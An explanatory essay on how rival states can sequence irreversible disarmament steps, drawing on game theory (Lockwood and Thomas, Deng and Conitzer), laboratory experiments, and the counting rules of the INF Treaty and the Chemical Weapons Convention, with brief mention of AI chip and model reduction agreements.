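# Sequencing and reciprocity of irreversible steps among rival states

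## Why the side that gives something up first is exposed

Arms reduction agreements commit rival states to give up weapons, materials or factories. Some steps, such as moving troops away from a border, are easy to reverse. But a state that has burned its nerve agent or crushed its missiles cannot recover them, and if its rival then declines to do the same, the first state is left with fewer arms against a rival that has kept its own. Sequencing settles who acts when, and how much at a time, so that neither side carries more of this risk than it can bear. The United States and China would face the same problem if they agreed to delete trained AI models or cut their stocks of AI chips.

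An *irreversible step* is an act a side takes under an agreement and cannot undo, or can undo only with enough expense and delay to matter to its rival. *Exposure* is what a side stands to lose if it takes a step and the other side does not take its own. *Restoration time* is how long a side would need to rebuild what it gave up. *Default* is the failure to take a promised step, whether openly or in secret. Secret default is worse for the other side, which keeps taking steps and so increases its exposure.

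### Promises that nobody can enforce

In most bargains, somebody has to perform first. A builder works before the customer pays, or the customer pays a deposit before the builder works, and both accept this because a court can enforce the contract. Hobbes (1651) argued in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that without such enforcement "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", since words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Any reasonable suspicion then voids the agreement, unless a common power can force both parties to perform. Hobbes added that the suspicion must rest on something that arose after the promise, because a danger the parties already knew about had not stopped them from promising.

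States have no such power above them. The nearest thing is the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, but the Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that it has jurisdiction over a state only if that state accepts it, either permanently or for a single dispute. A state can file a case without any basis for jurisdiction, but according to a text from the Council of Europe, the case can then proceed only if the respondent consents, either by declaration or simply by appearing in court to plead its case. If the loser ignored a judgment, enforcement would fall to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto.

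In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why companies benefit from the legal right to be sued. That right lets them borrow money and sign contracts, since nobody lends to a firm that cannot bind itself. A powerful state cannot bind itself in this way, even when it sincerely wants to.

### What leaving a treaty gives back

Most arms treaties allow members to withdraw, but a state that does so regains its freedom to act but not what it has destroyed. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines and obliges its members to destroy their stocks. Finland gave notice in July 2025 and ceased to be a member on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026); Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had taken similar steps. Finland still had to replace its mines. In October 2026, fifteen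 months after giving notice, it was moving to restart domestic production and planned to make a million, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). The following month, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) put the combined Polish and Finnish plans in the millions. Mines are among the simplest weapons to make, so a missile force would take much longer to rebuild.

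Carrying out an agreement irreversibly is valuable because a government that later leaves it needs time to rearm. An agreement built only on promises lasts as long as both governments want it to. Once both have destroyed their stocks, a government that walks out gains nothing immediately, and its rival has time to notice and respond. Schelling gives the example of two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes. If neither can trust the other's word, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

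How early a state does the hard-to-reverse work also matters. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from the verification research centre VERTIC in London, imagine a state that gives up its last nuclear weapon and decides a year later, perhaps under a new leader, to rebuild. If it left disposing of its weapons material and closing its enrichment plants to the end, most of both will still be there, but if it did that work years earlier, it cannot rearm promptly. They see predictability as arguably the most important benefit, since a rival that can estimate how long rebuilding would take knows how much warning it would get.

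Governments value a rival's irreversible step because it can't be undone, and they fear going first for the same reason. Cliff and colleagues concede that a nuclear-armed state may be less willing to disarm if it knows it can never go back. They describe the writer Jonathan Schell's case for deliberately keeping some reversibility. He argued that if every former nuclear power could rebuild, each would hold back from rearming, knowing that the others could quickly follow. The US National Academy of Sciences accepted that a right to keep this ability would also weaken the motive to hide a few warheads as insurance. But it objected that permitted weapons work would give cover to forbidden work, and that states poised to resume production might race each other to rearm in a crisis. Both arguments depend on how long rebuilding takes, and neither has had a real test because no group of nuclear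 rivals has disarmed to zero.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Almost no act of disarmament is strictly irreversible. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* calls the strict notion a fiction, because a state that has built nuclear weapons once can build them again far more easily. The objection is sound, so it makes sense to define irreversibility by how costly and slow an act is to reverse. Cliff and colleagues do this, placing acts on a scale from readily reversible to very difficult and costly to reverse. Treaty language is looser. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, requires destruction that is "essentially irreversible". In the nuclear field, Mayhew (2025) finds that the shared understanding of the word remains rather general despite considerable effort.

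Some steps can be reversed much faster than others. If weapons are locked in a store under an inspector's seal, the owner can break the seal and carry them out within hours. The rival can see that the seal was broken, but the seal doesn't stop the owner from taking the weapons. A disabled machine takes longer to restore. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, the disablement work aimed to keep the facilities from restarting for about a year, which Cliff and colleagues call hardly an irreversible setback.

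Destroying a warhead is harder to reverse, but how much harder depends on what else the state keeps. If it takes the warhead apart but keeps the pit (the core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium) and the plant that assembles warheads, it can put the weapon back together. If it also destroys the pit, disposes of its other weapons material and closes the plants that could make more, it has to start again near the beginning, though it still knows how to build a warhead. A schedule that counts destroyed warheads and ignores pits and plants therefore overstates what each side has given up.

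The faster a side can rebuild, the less it risks by going first, and the less its step reassures its rival. A side that could rebuild in a month would be weak only for a month. A side with a hidden reserve, meaning holdings it left out of its opening declaration, can destroy everything it declared and still have a restoration time of zero.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, hold similar weapons and agree to destroy them. If both destroy their weapons, each gains 4 from lower costs and a smaller risk of war. If only one does, it loses 10 and the other gains 6. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. The units are arbitrary, and only the order of the outcomes and their rough size matter.

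| | B destroys | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A destroys | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 10, B gains 6 |
| A keeps | A gains 6, B loses 10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A destroys its weapons first, B can destroy its own and gain 4, or keep them and gain 6. B therefore keeps them, and A loses 10. A can foresee this, and because doing nothing leaves it at 0, it does not disarm. Both states end at 0, although both knew that each would gain 4 if both disarmed. B gains only 2 more by keeping its weapons than by destroying them, but that is enough to expose A to a loss of 10.

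This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each have a reason not to. Whatever B does, A does better by keeping its weapons (6 rather than 4 if B destroys its own, 0 rather than a loss of 10 if B keeps them), and the same holds for B. Agreeing to act at the same moment therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Schelling likewise concludes that if the two must move simultaneously, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) applies the same reasoning with slightly different numbers. Its players may permanently give up an option before play starts, but neither gives up the option to defect, because the other would then keep it and use it.

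This result depends on the payoffs. If being the only side to keep its weapons were worth just 3 to B, because of the cost of maintaining them or the anger of its allies, B would follow A's lead and gain 4. But A cannot see B's payoffs, so it has to estimate the chance, p, that B will follow. Starting is then worth 4p − 10(1 − p) to A, which is positive only when p exceeds 10/14, or about 71 per cent, and few governments are that sure a rival will follow.

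A's risk also depends on what it has left after its step. Deng and Conitzer change their example by giving each player a third option, which they label "Painful". A player who has given up defecting and then meets a defector does better by choosing Painful than by cooperating (0.5 against 0), and this cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 0.5. The second player then also gives up defecting, because it gets 3 if both do so and cooperate, but only 0.5 if it defects. In the example of A and B, A could safely go first if it kept some response that would lower B's payoff by more than 2 and that A would want to use once B had defaulted. B would not believe a threat that would hurt A more than it helped.

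Irreversibility leaves the injured side fewer ways to respond to a default. In a long-running bargain over tariffs, for example, the injured side can punish a default by going back to its old behaviour. Economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas show in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002) that irreversibility helps cooperation by preventing backsliding but harms it by removing this punishment. The injured side can then only refuse to take further steps. If both sides exchange everything at once, there are no further steps to refuse, and in the model the parties never move to full cooperation in one jump. Lockwood and Thomas expect the result to apply to disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

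### Like for like, and an act for a promise

In the example, both sides give up the same kind of thing. In such trades, warheads for warheads or missiles for missiles, the first side's exposure ends when the second gives up its share. After that, either side would need time to rebuild, and the other could use that time to rebuild too. But equal numbers can still leave the sides unequally exposed. If one side could replace its missiles in one year and the other would need five, a missile-for-missile schedule favours the faster side, and the schedule should account for this.

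Other bargains exchange an irreversible act for a promise that can be taken back. For example, one state dismantles its enrichment plant and ships out its uranium, and the other lifts economic sanctions. Even if both comply on time and in full, the first state remains exposed, because it would need years to rebuild the plant and the other could reimpose sanctions with a signature. A like-for-like trade ends the temptation to default once both sides have acted, but here the temptation returns with every election and every unrelated dispute. The state that gave up its plant has also lost its obvious means of retaliation, restarting the plant.

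The promise of relief has some value even if sanctions return, because the sanctioned state keeps what it earned while they were off. The side offering relief can make the exchange more even by providing part of the relief in a form it cannot take back, such as cash or delivered goods, at the moment the other side takes its irreversible step. It can exchange the rest for steps that are easy to reverse, such as sealing a storage site or switching off a machine, so that if one side reverses its steps, the other can too.

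### Ways to reduce the exposure

Four devices make it possible for rivals to start. They can take smaller steps, so that if one side defaults, the side that has gone first loses one instalment instead of the whole 10. They can act together, each destroying its share within the same short period and in the other's sight, so that neither is far ahead for long. If they distrust each other too much even for that, one side can take a limited step alone, small enough that it could absorb the loss, and continue only if the rival reciprocates. A third party can also take custody of the material, so that neither side has to leave it in the other's hands.

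## How large each step should be

Schelling argued that rivals who would never risk one large exchange may manage a series of small ones. He imagined two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Whoever pays first risks the whole sum. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking no more than one instalment at a time. The instalments still to come also give each party something to lose by cheating.

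### Ten steps in place of one

States A and B can treat their weapons the same way. Suppose they divide the work into ten equal steps, each with a tenth of the stakes in the earlier example. If both take a step, each gains 0.4. If only A takes it, A loses 1 and B gains 0.6. A goes first in every step and stops for good as soon as B misses one.

| B defaults at | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
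| step 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| step 2 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| step 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| step 9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| step 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| never | 4 | 4 |

If B defaults at the first step, it gains 0.6, compared with 4 for completing all ten. In the single exchange, B gained 6 by defaulting. A's worst outcome improves from a loss of 10 to a loss of 1. From the fourth step onwards, A's gains from earlier steps exceed what it would lose if B defaulted, so nearly all of A's risk lies in the first three steps.

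A therefore needs much less confidence to start. Let p be the chance that B will carry out all ten steps, and assume the worst case for A, in which B otherwise defaults at the first step. Starting is then worth 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 20 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the single exchange. With a hundred steps the threshold would be under 3 per cent, but each step has to be checked before the next begins, and a hundred inspections could take longer than either government stays in office.

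### The last step

The row for step 10 shows the plan's flaw. At the final step, A has no further step to withhold, and B gets 4.2 by defaulting but 4 by finishing. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to take its own tenth step and lose 1. The ninth step then becomes the last. B would get 3.8 by defaulting there and 3.6 by completing it, so it would default. A can foresee this too, so it skips the ninth step. The same reasoning rules out the eighth step and every earlier one. If both sides know which step is the last, and each knows that the other can reason this way, they never begin.

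People in laboratory experiments do not follow the argument that far. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson compared groups who knew which round would be the last with groups whose game ended at random. Participants in these games divide their money between themselves and a common pot that benefits everyone. Both kinds of group gave similar amounts in the early rounds. In later rounds the groups facing a random end gave more, and the stopping rule mattered more than the length of the game. A known end date seems to reduce cooperation as it approaches rather than eliminate it from the start.

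One of two ways to deal with the last step is to make it so small that B would lose more outside the schedule by defaulting than it would gain. In the single exchange, B gained 2 more by defaulting than by complying. At the tenth of ten steps it gains only 0.2 more, and with a hundred steps it would gain 0.02 more at the last. If defaulting would also lose B a trade deal or the goodwill of an ally, and B values that at more than 0.2, it will take the tenth step. A then has no reason to hold back, and the unravelling never starts.

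The other way is to have no last step that anyone can identify in advance. The reductions continue, each smaller than the one before, so there is always something left to withhold.

### When the only punishment is to stop

Lockwood and Thomas work out how large the steps in such an open-ended plan can be. In their model, two players each choose a level of cooperation, c, in every period, and can never lower it. For disarmament, c is how much a state has destroyed so far. Each player's payoff in a period, π(own level, rival's level), falls as its own level rises and increases with its rival's. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. At δ = 0.8, a gain of 1 in the next period is worth 0.8 now.

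Suppose both players are meant to move together along a path c(1), c(2), c(3) and so on. A player who defaults in period t stays at c(t−1), while its rival, moving at the same moment, goes up to c(t). The rival can only refuse to go further, and the defaulter then has no reason to move either, so both stay where they are for good. The defaulter collects π(c(t−1), c(t)) in that period and in every later one, which is worth π(c(t−1), c(t)) / (1 − δ) in total. The plan holds if, for every t,

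π(c(t−1), c(t)) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(c(t), c(t)) + δπ(c(t+1), c(t+1)) + δ²π(c(t+2), c(t+2)) + …

At every step, a player must get at least as much by keeping to the plan, with later periods counting for less, as it would by holding back once and living with the result for ever.

The plan therefore can have no last step. If the levels ever stopped rising, a player at the final increase would have no later increases to lose and would gain by holding back. In any plan with some cooperation, the levels keep rising towards a limit they never reach. In the best plan, the two sides of the condition are equal at every step, because any slack would let both players take a bigger step and benefit sooner.

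Lockwood and Thomas illustrate this with an example in which the discount factor is 0.8. A player that cooperates at level c lowers its own payoff by c²/2 and raises its rival's by c. Each further unit of cooperation therefore lowers the player's own payoff by more than the last, but always raises the rival's by 1. If both cooperate at level c, each earns c − c²/2 per period, which is highest at c = 1, where each earns 0.5.

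With these payoffs, the equality for two successive periods becomes

c(t+1) − c(t) = [c(t)² − c(t−1)²] / 1.6

Summing these differences from the start, where c = 0, gives c(t+1) = c(1) + c(t)²/1.6. The largest first step for which the path converges is 0.4, so the best plan is c(t+1) = 0.4 + c(t)²/1.6.

| Period | Level | Size of step | Payoff to each side that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
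| 2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.037 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.620 | 0.027 | 0.428 |
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.009 | 0.452 |
| limit | 0.800 | | 0.480 |

A player that holds back in period 2 stays at 0.4 while its rival moves to 0.5, and earns 0.42 in that period and every later one. Complying would have earned it less in periods 2 to 4 (0.375, 0.402 and 0.417) but more from period 5 on. At this level of patience the two streams of earnings are worth the same to the player, so no larger step would keep it complying.

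The first step covers half of all the reductions the two sides will ever make. It can be this large because each player gives up little by cooperating early in this example and has the most future cooperation to lose at the start. Later steps must be small because by then little cooperation is left to withhold. The outcome is also sensitive to the size of the first step. Lockwood and Thomas simulate starts of 0.399 and 0.4001 alongside 0.4. A start of 0.399 leads to a limit of 0.76, so starting 0.001 lower reduces the limit by 0.04. A start of 0.4001 leads to no limit. Its steps eventually begin to grow again and would carry both players past the point where more cooperation helps either of them, so the plan is not sustainable.

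The path stops at 0.8 even though both players would be better off at 1. A player who takes a further small step near level c lowers its own payoff by c per unit. By defaulting, it would forfeit the rival's next step, which brings 1 per unit but arrives a period later, so it is worth only 0.8. Once c passes 0.8, the player loses more by taking the step than by defaulting. Lockwood and Thomas show that players stop short of the ideal level whenever payoffs change smoothly, however patient they are, because close to that level the gain from a little more joint cooperation shrinks towards zero while the gain from holding back does not. In this example they lose little by stopping at 0.8, where each earns 0.48 per period out of a possible 0.5. They lose more from the slow approach, which brings the average value of the whole plan down to 0.4.

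More frequent steps reduce this loss. The discount factor applies to the time between steps, and Lockwood and Thomas find that the inefficiency disappears as that time shrinks to zero. If a gain next year is worth 0.8 of a gain today, a gain next quarter is worth about 0.95. Quarterly steps would therefore raise the limit in the example from 0.8 to about 0.95. But this works only if each side can tell within the quarter whether the other has complied. If inspectors need a year to confirm a step, the period is a year, even if destruction is scheduled every quarter.

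### Sizing the steps for A and B

Rising costs kept the limit of cooperation below the ideal. Lockwood and Thomas also solve a case in which costs and benefits are proportional to the amount of cooperation until it is complete. In this case, players below a critical level of patience cannot cooperate at all, while more patient players can come as close to full cooperation as they like. In the best plan for these patient players, each step is a fixed fraction of the one before.

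The stakes of A and B are also proportional, so the same condition can set the size of their steps. This calculation assumes that gains and losses arrive every year, both states act at the same moment, and the discount factor is still 0.8. A state that complies with a step removing a share s of each arsenal gains 4s a year. A state that holds back while its rival complies gains 6s, or 2s more, but forfeits 4 a year for every unit of later reduction. Those later gains are discounted more the further off they are. Complying is at least as good as holding back if four times the discounted sum of all later steps is at least 2s. A step is therefore safe for A and B if *the later steps, discounted, add up to at least half of it*.

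In a plan of ten equal steps, the first nine pass this test. At the ninth, the one remaining step is worth 0.8 of the current one, which is more than half. The tenth fails because nothing follows it. The states can fix this by splitting the last tenth into steps of 5 per cent of the original arsenal, then 2.5, then 1.25, halving each time. Discounted at 0.8, the steps after any of these add up to two thirds of its value, which passes. After seven such halvings, less than 0.1 per cent of the original arsenal is left, and the two governments can reasonably rely on other interests to secure the remainder.

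The fastest plan that passes the test starts with much larger steps. Each step is about 42 per cent of the one before, so the states destroy 58 per cent of their arsenals in the first year, then 24, 10 and 4 per cent. This is the best plan only if each state is certain that it has judged the other's payoffs correctly. A state that took the first step alone would lose 5.8 a year and could not undo the step. The ten-step plan with a tapering end takes years longer but caps that loss at 1. Which plan is better depends on whether a government is more worried about a slow agreement or about misjudging its rival.

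So far both sides have moved at the same time. Lockwood and Thomas also let them take turns, each moving up to the next level on the path. Any plan that holds when players take turns also holds when they move together, so taking turns never allows a better result. In the proportional case, however, the difference becomes negligible when the players are patient, because taking turns only delays each benefit by a period. The order of moves matters much more when one side doubts the other's intentions, a case the model leaves out.

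In an earlier version of the paper, from 1999, Lockwood and Thomas asked what happens if each side can take back a small fixed percentage of its cooperation. Defaulting becomes more tempting, because the defaulter can reverse some of its earlier steps as well as stop. But the punishment also becomes harsher, because the injured side can rebuild as well as stop. For small amounts of reversibility, the harsher punishment outweighs the added temptation, and in the proportional case it does so for any amount. A schedule might therefore hold together better if both sides kept some ability to rebuild until late in the process. This agrees with Jonathan Schell's argument for keeping some reversibility, and it has the same drawback, which is that each side is less reassured.

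### What to give up first

A schedule also has to set which weapons go first. Deng and Conitzer (2017) model two players who take turns giving up options. Either can stop at any time, and then both play with the options they have left. A player's *security level* is the payoff it can guarantee itself even if the other player does its worst. Deng and Conitzer prove that a plan can hold if and only if, at every turn, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than its payoff from completing the plan. A negotiator can apply this to a draft schedule by checking that neither side could ever stop, absorb any retaliation, and still be better off than if it had completed the schedule.

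Checking a draft this way is quick, but finding a workable one may take a long time. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a desired outcome can be reached is NP-complete, even if the plan has only three turns. With two turns or fewer, the question is easy. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Two states with three or four types of weapon could still have a computer try every order. The result matters more for large arsenals with many types, because the number of possible orders grows very rapidly with the number of types.

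A state that scraps a weapon usually gives up every strategy that used it, so *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) has players give up resources instead of individual strategies. In its first example, each player has two resources, x and y. Using x brings its owner 1 and costs the rival 2. Using y brings its owner nothing and also costs the rival 2. If neither player gives anything up, both use x and each ends at −1. Both end at 0 if player 0 gives up x, then player 1 gives up both x and y, and then player 0 gives up y. Player 1 goes along after the first move because player 0 still has y. If player 1 kept its resources and used x, player 0 would use y, and player 1 would end at −1 again.

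Player 0 first gave up the weapon it was tempted to use and kept the one that was only good for punishing. Deng and Conitzer extend this to a rule for two players who can give up resources in fractions and want to finish in as few rounds as possible. Among the weapons that help their owner and hurt the rival, each player first gives up those that benefit it most per unit of harm to the rival. Weapons that bring their owner nothing go last. A state following this rule would give up early the weapons it would gain most from using in an attack, and keep those fit only for retaliation until near the end. But if using a weapon would also hurt its owner, and players carry out only threats they would want to carry out, the threat isn't believable, so the weapon deters nothing and might as well go first.

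Many more agreements are possible if players can give up a fraction of their holdings at a time. If each player has only x, neither can safely give it all up at once, because the other would keep its own. But they can take turns cutting their holdings in half. Both start at −1. After player 0's first cut, it is at −1.5 and player 1 is at 0. After player 1's cut, both are at −0.5. The second round leaves both at −0.25, and ten rounds bring them within a thousandth of 0. Half is the largest cut that works here, because if player 0 gave up more than half at once, player 1 could stop and end above 0, better than it could do by completing the plan.

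Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for fractional removal. A suitable sequence of cuts can bring the players close to almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its initial security level, and the number of rounds grows slowly with the precision required. The shortest sequence is easy to compute for two players, but for many players the problem is again NP-complete, even if each holds only one resource.

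A known final round would undo these plans as well. Deng and Conitzer avoid this in the 2017 paper by having the players toss a coin after each turn that ends the disarmament with probability q. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4, and mutual defection gives each player 1. At each turn a player multiplies the maximum it can devote to defecting by a fraction k, which can be read as cutting a stock of weapons. The plan holds only if q is at most 2/3 and k is at least 1/(3(1 − q)).

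If the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending, k must be at least 0.37, so each player can cut its stock by up to 63 per cent at a turn. At a 50 per cent chance, it can cut by at most a third, and at two thirds it can't cut at all. An agreement that is more likely to collapse suddenly, through an election or a crisis elsewhere, needs smaller steps because each side has less to gain from the steps still to come.

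### Laboratory tests

The players in these models calculate correctly and know each other's payoffs. In *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested real people in a repeated game where pairs contribute to a common good. They varied whether players could take contributions back and how well each could observe the other's. Irreversibility lowered contributions in the early periods. It also made any gap between the two players' opening contributions persist, so a player who began by giving more tended to stay ahead. When players could not observe each other properly, they found it harder to match what the other gave, and the pair's contributions fell and stayed low. In an earlier version of the study, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2020) attribute both effects to conditional cooperators, people who give if others give.

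Lockwood and Thomas's best plan begins with its largest step. The participants in this experiment instead started more cautiously when they could not take a contribution back. A schedule with a large first step may therefore require more than people are willing to risk. The lasting gap suggests that a government that opens with a generous cut, expecting its rival to catch up, may stay exposed for a long time.

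The best-known evidence for starting small comes from a different kind of game. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) recruited 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing and placed them in 64 groups of four. In each period, every participant had 20 points and could contribute either that period's stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake. Participants could not talk, did not know the number of periods or the later stakes, and learned only whether all four had contributed.

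The groups faced different stakes in the first six of twelve periods and the same high stake in the last six. The high stake was 14 points, or 12 in two of the eighteen sessions. Some groups faced it from the start. Others had a stake of 2 points for the first six periods. For the rest, the stake started at 2 points and rose by 2 each period to 12.

| Path of the stake | Groups | Groups with full cooperation in the last period |
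|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 16.7% |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 18 | 33.3% |
| Gradual rise | 18 | 61.1% |

When the stake rose gradually, 11 of 18 groups were cooperating at the end, compared with 6 after a sudden jump and 3 with a high stake throughout. The jump is the most useful comparison for designing a schedule, because those groups also had six low-stake periods in which to learn to trust each other, but many did not carry that trust over to a stake seven times as large. Ye and colleagues argue that success at one level makes people more confident that others will contribute at a slightly higher level, but gives them little reason to expect contributions at a much higher one. A disarmament plan that begins with symbolic gestures and then requires a huge reduction would have the same flaw.

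The trust was also fragile. After the twelve periods, the researchers reshuffled everyone into new groups at the high stake. Participants whose stakes had risen gradually were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others, but they became less willing when contributions in their new groups went unrewarded.

How much of this applies to rival states depends on what keeps them from cooperating. In Ye and colleagues' game, nobody gains by defaulting while the others contribute, so people hold back only because they fear that someone else will default. States in a Prisoner's Dilemma are also tempted to default because they would gain by it. The stakes in the experiment don't accumulate either, since each period is a separate project and contributing to one doesn't reduce anyone's capacity later. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson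 that did include the temptation. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma twice, with a fixed total stake that the researchers divided between the two rounds in different ways. Putting less in the first round and more in the second worked best, but few people cooperated in the high-stake round even then. These experiments therefore support small first steps much more strongly as a way to overcome fear than as a way to overcome temptation.

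Theory and experiment lead to different conclusions about the opening step because they address different problems. If both governments are confident about each other's interests and worry only about the temptation to cheat, the early steps can be large and should shrink towards the end. If each doubts that the other means to comply at all, the first steps should be small and grow as evidence of compliance accumulates. Rival states usually have both problems, so their schedule would start with small steps, reach the largest in the middle, when trust has built up and plenty of reductions remain, and end with small ones.

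### Unequal sides and thresholds

All of this assumes two similar states. Lockwood and Thomas call their assumption of identical payoffs somewhat restrictive and leave unequal players to future work. In the example, suppose B would gain 9 from being the only armed side, perhaps because it has more territorial claims to press, while A would still gain 6. At a step of size s, B would now earn 5s more a year by holding back, so the discounted later steps must add up to at least one and a quarter times the current one. A plan that halves the step each time still restrains A, but B would default. At a discount factor of 0.8, each step in the tail has to be at least 69 per cent of the one before to restrain B. The schedule has to be slow enough for the side with the stronger temptation, even if the other side would keep to a faster one.

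The models also assume that each player sees what the other has done. Deng and Conitzer (2018) list imperfect observation and rearming among the things still to be modelled. If one side has a hidden reserve, its rival will misjudge every later step. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that even honest partners give less when they cannot see each other clearly.

Thresholds cause more trouble for small steps. Splitting an exchange into ten steps cuts the exposure at each step to a tenth only if every weapon matters equally, but a single step can leave a force unable to do its job. A state with 100 missiles might need about 30 to be confident that enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back. If it gives up ten at a time, the first seven steps reduce its security only a little. The eighth takes it to 20, and if its rival defaults at that point, the state faces most of the danger it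 would have faced in a single exchange. Smaller steps do not help, because the state still has to go from 30 to 29 at some point. It can agree to stop at 30, or the two sides can cross the threshold together within a short period.

Conversely, some benefits of disarmament may appear only when it is complete, for instance if a government worries as much about a rival's last ten warheads as about its first thousand. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, each side loses half a unit of payoff for every unit of cooperation it gives, while its benefit from the rival's cooperation rises steadily to 1, then jumps to 2 on completion. The two sides never complete the process, however patient they are, and their average payoff approaches 0.5 instead of a possible 1.5. The jump comes only with the final step, after which neither side has anything left to withhold. An agreement that aims for zero weapons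 therefore needs something outside the schedule to secure the last step, such as a guarantee from other powers or a benefit that both sides receive only when the last weapon is gone.

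## Schedules in which both sides destroy together

The plans for A and B worked best when both took each step in the same period. Negotiators writing such a plan into a treaty have to agree on what to count, what each side starts with, how to divide the cuts, when to check progress and which weapons go first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, gave its members ten years to destroy their weapons and let them keep more than half of the most dangerous ones until the last three. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres in three years, and they finished most of the work well before the deadline.

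States that agree to destroy weapons together rarely do so on the same day. Under the INF Treaty, each government set its own destruction dates within the treaty's deadlines. A side's exposure under such a schedule depends on how much it can destroy before it learns that the other has stopped.

### What to count

The choice of unit can change which side looks stronger. The Soviet Union destroyed 809 intermediate-range missiles (1,000 kilometres and above) of the types it had in service, and the United States destroyed 677, so their missile counts were fairly close. But the SS-20, the main Soviet missile, carried three warheads and the American Pershing II one, according to the history of the US inspection agency on the Federation of American Scientists website. If every other missile is counted as carrying one warhead, the Soviet Union had about 2,100 warheads and the United States 677. An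 equal ceiling on missiles could have left the Soviet side with three times as many warheads.

The negotiators therefore set the interim ceilings in warheads. Under the treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), each missile counts as carrying the largest number of warheads listed for its type, however many are on board. This is less accurate than counting real warheads, but inspectors don't have to look inside each nose cone.

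Chemical weapons are harder to compare because states hold them as bulk liquid, filled shells, empty shells and spraying equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), divides them into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, and states measure these chemicals by weight. Category 3 covers empty munitions, measured by the volume they could hold, and specialised equipment, counted by the item.

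Binary weapons, which hold two chemicals that form a poison only when mixed, needed their own rule. A state counts the key chemical as the tonnes of finished agent it would yield. It must destroy the other chemical in the same proportion, and any surplus of it in the first two years of operations. Without this rule, a state could have filled its early quota with the less important ingredient.

The Convention leaves a similar gap within Category 1, where the quotas are percentages of the whole category. A tonne of nerve agent can kill far more people than a tonne of mustard gas, but a state with both can meet its early quotas with mustard gas alone and keep its nerve agent until the last phase. The INF negotiators closed such a gap by requiring that, at the interim deadline, ballistic missiles make up no larger a share of each side's intermediate-range force than on 1 November 1987. All the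 Soviet types in service were ballistic, so the rule restricted only the United States, which could not scrap its slow cruise missiles first and keep all its Pershing II ballistic missiles. The same problem would arise in chip agreements, because one newer AI chip does the work of many older ones.

### The starting figure

Reductions set as percentages depend on an accurate declaration of the starting numbers. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* lists what the two INF governments held on 1 November 1987, five weeks before they signed the treaty. The United States had 689 intermediate-range and 178 shorter-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had 826 and 926. Both governments updated their figures when the treaty came into force in June 1988, so the numbers they destroyed differ slightly from those declared for November. An official of the US inspection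 agency, quoted in National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s*, said his inspectors then had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet sites and check the data.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares the amount of each chemical, the coordinates of every store and its contents. From then on nothing may leave the stores except to be destroyed. Workers may maintain the weapons but may not replace the agent or the shells. This freeze keeps the declaration accurate while inspectors check it, and leaves any state that later defaults with an ageing stock.

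The United States was already running a destruction plant on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific when its government wrote *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, a commentary on the treaty. The commentary explains that weapons destroyed before the Convention came into force don't count towards the first quota. A state that starts early therefore lowers its baseline and gets no credit for it, while a rival that waits can count everything it destroys. To encourage early starts, negotiators could give credit for any destruction that the other side's inspectors had watched.

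### The Convention's order of destruction

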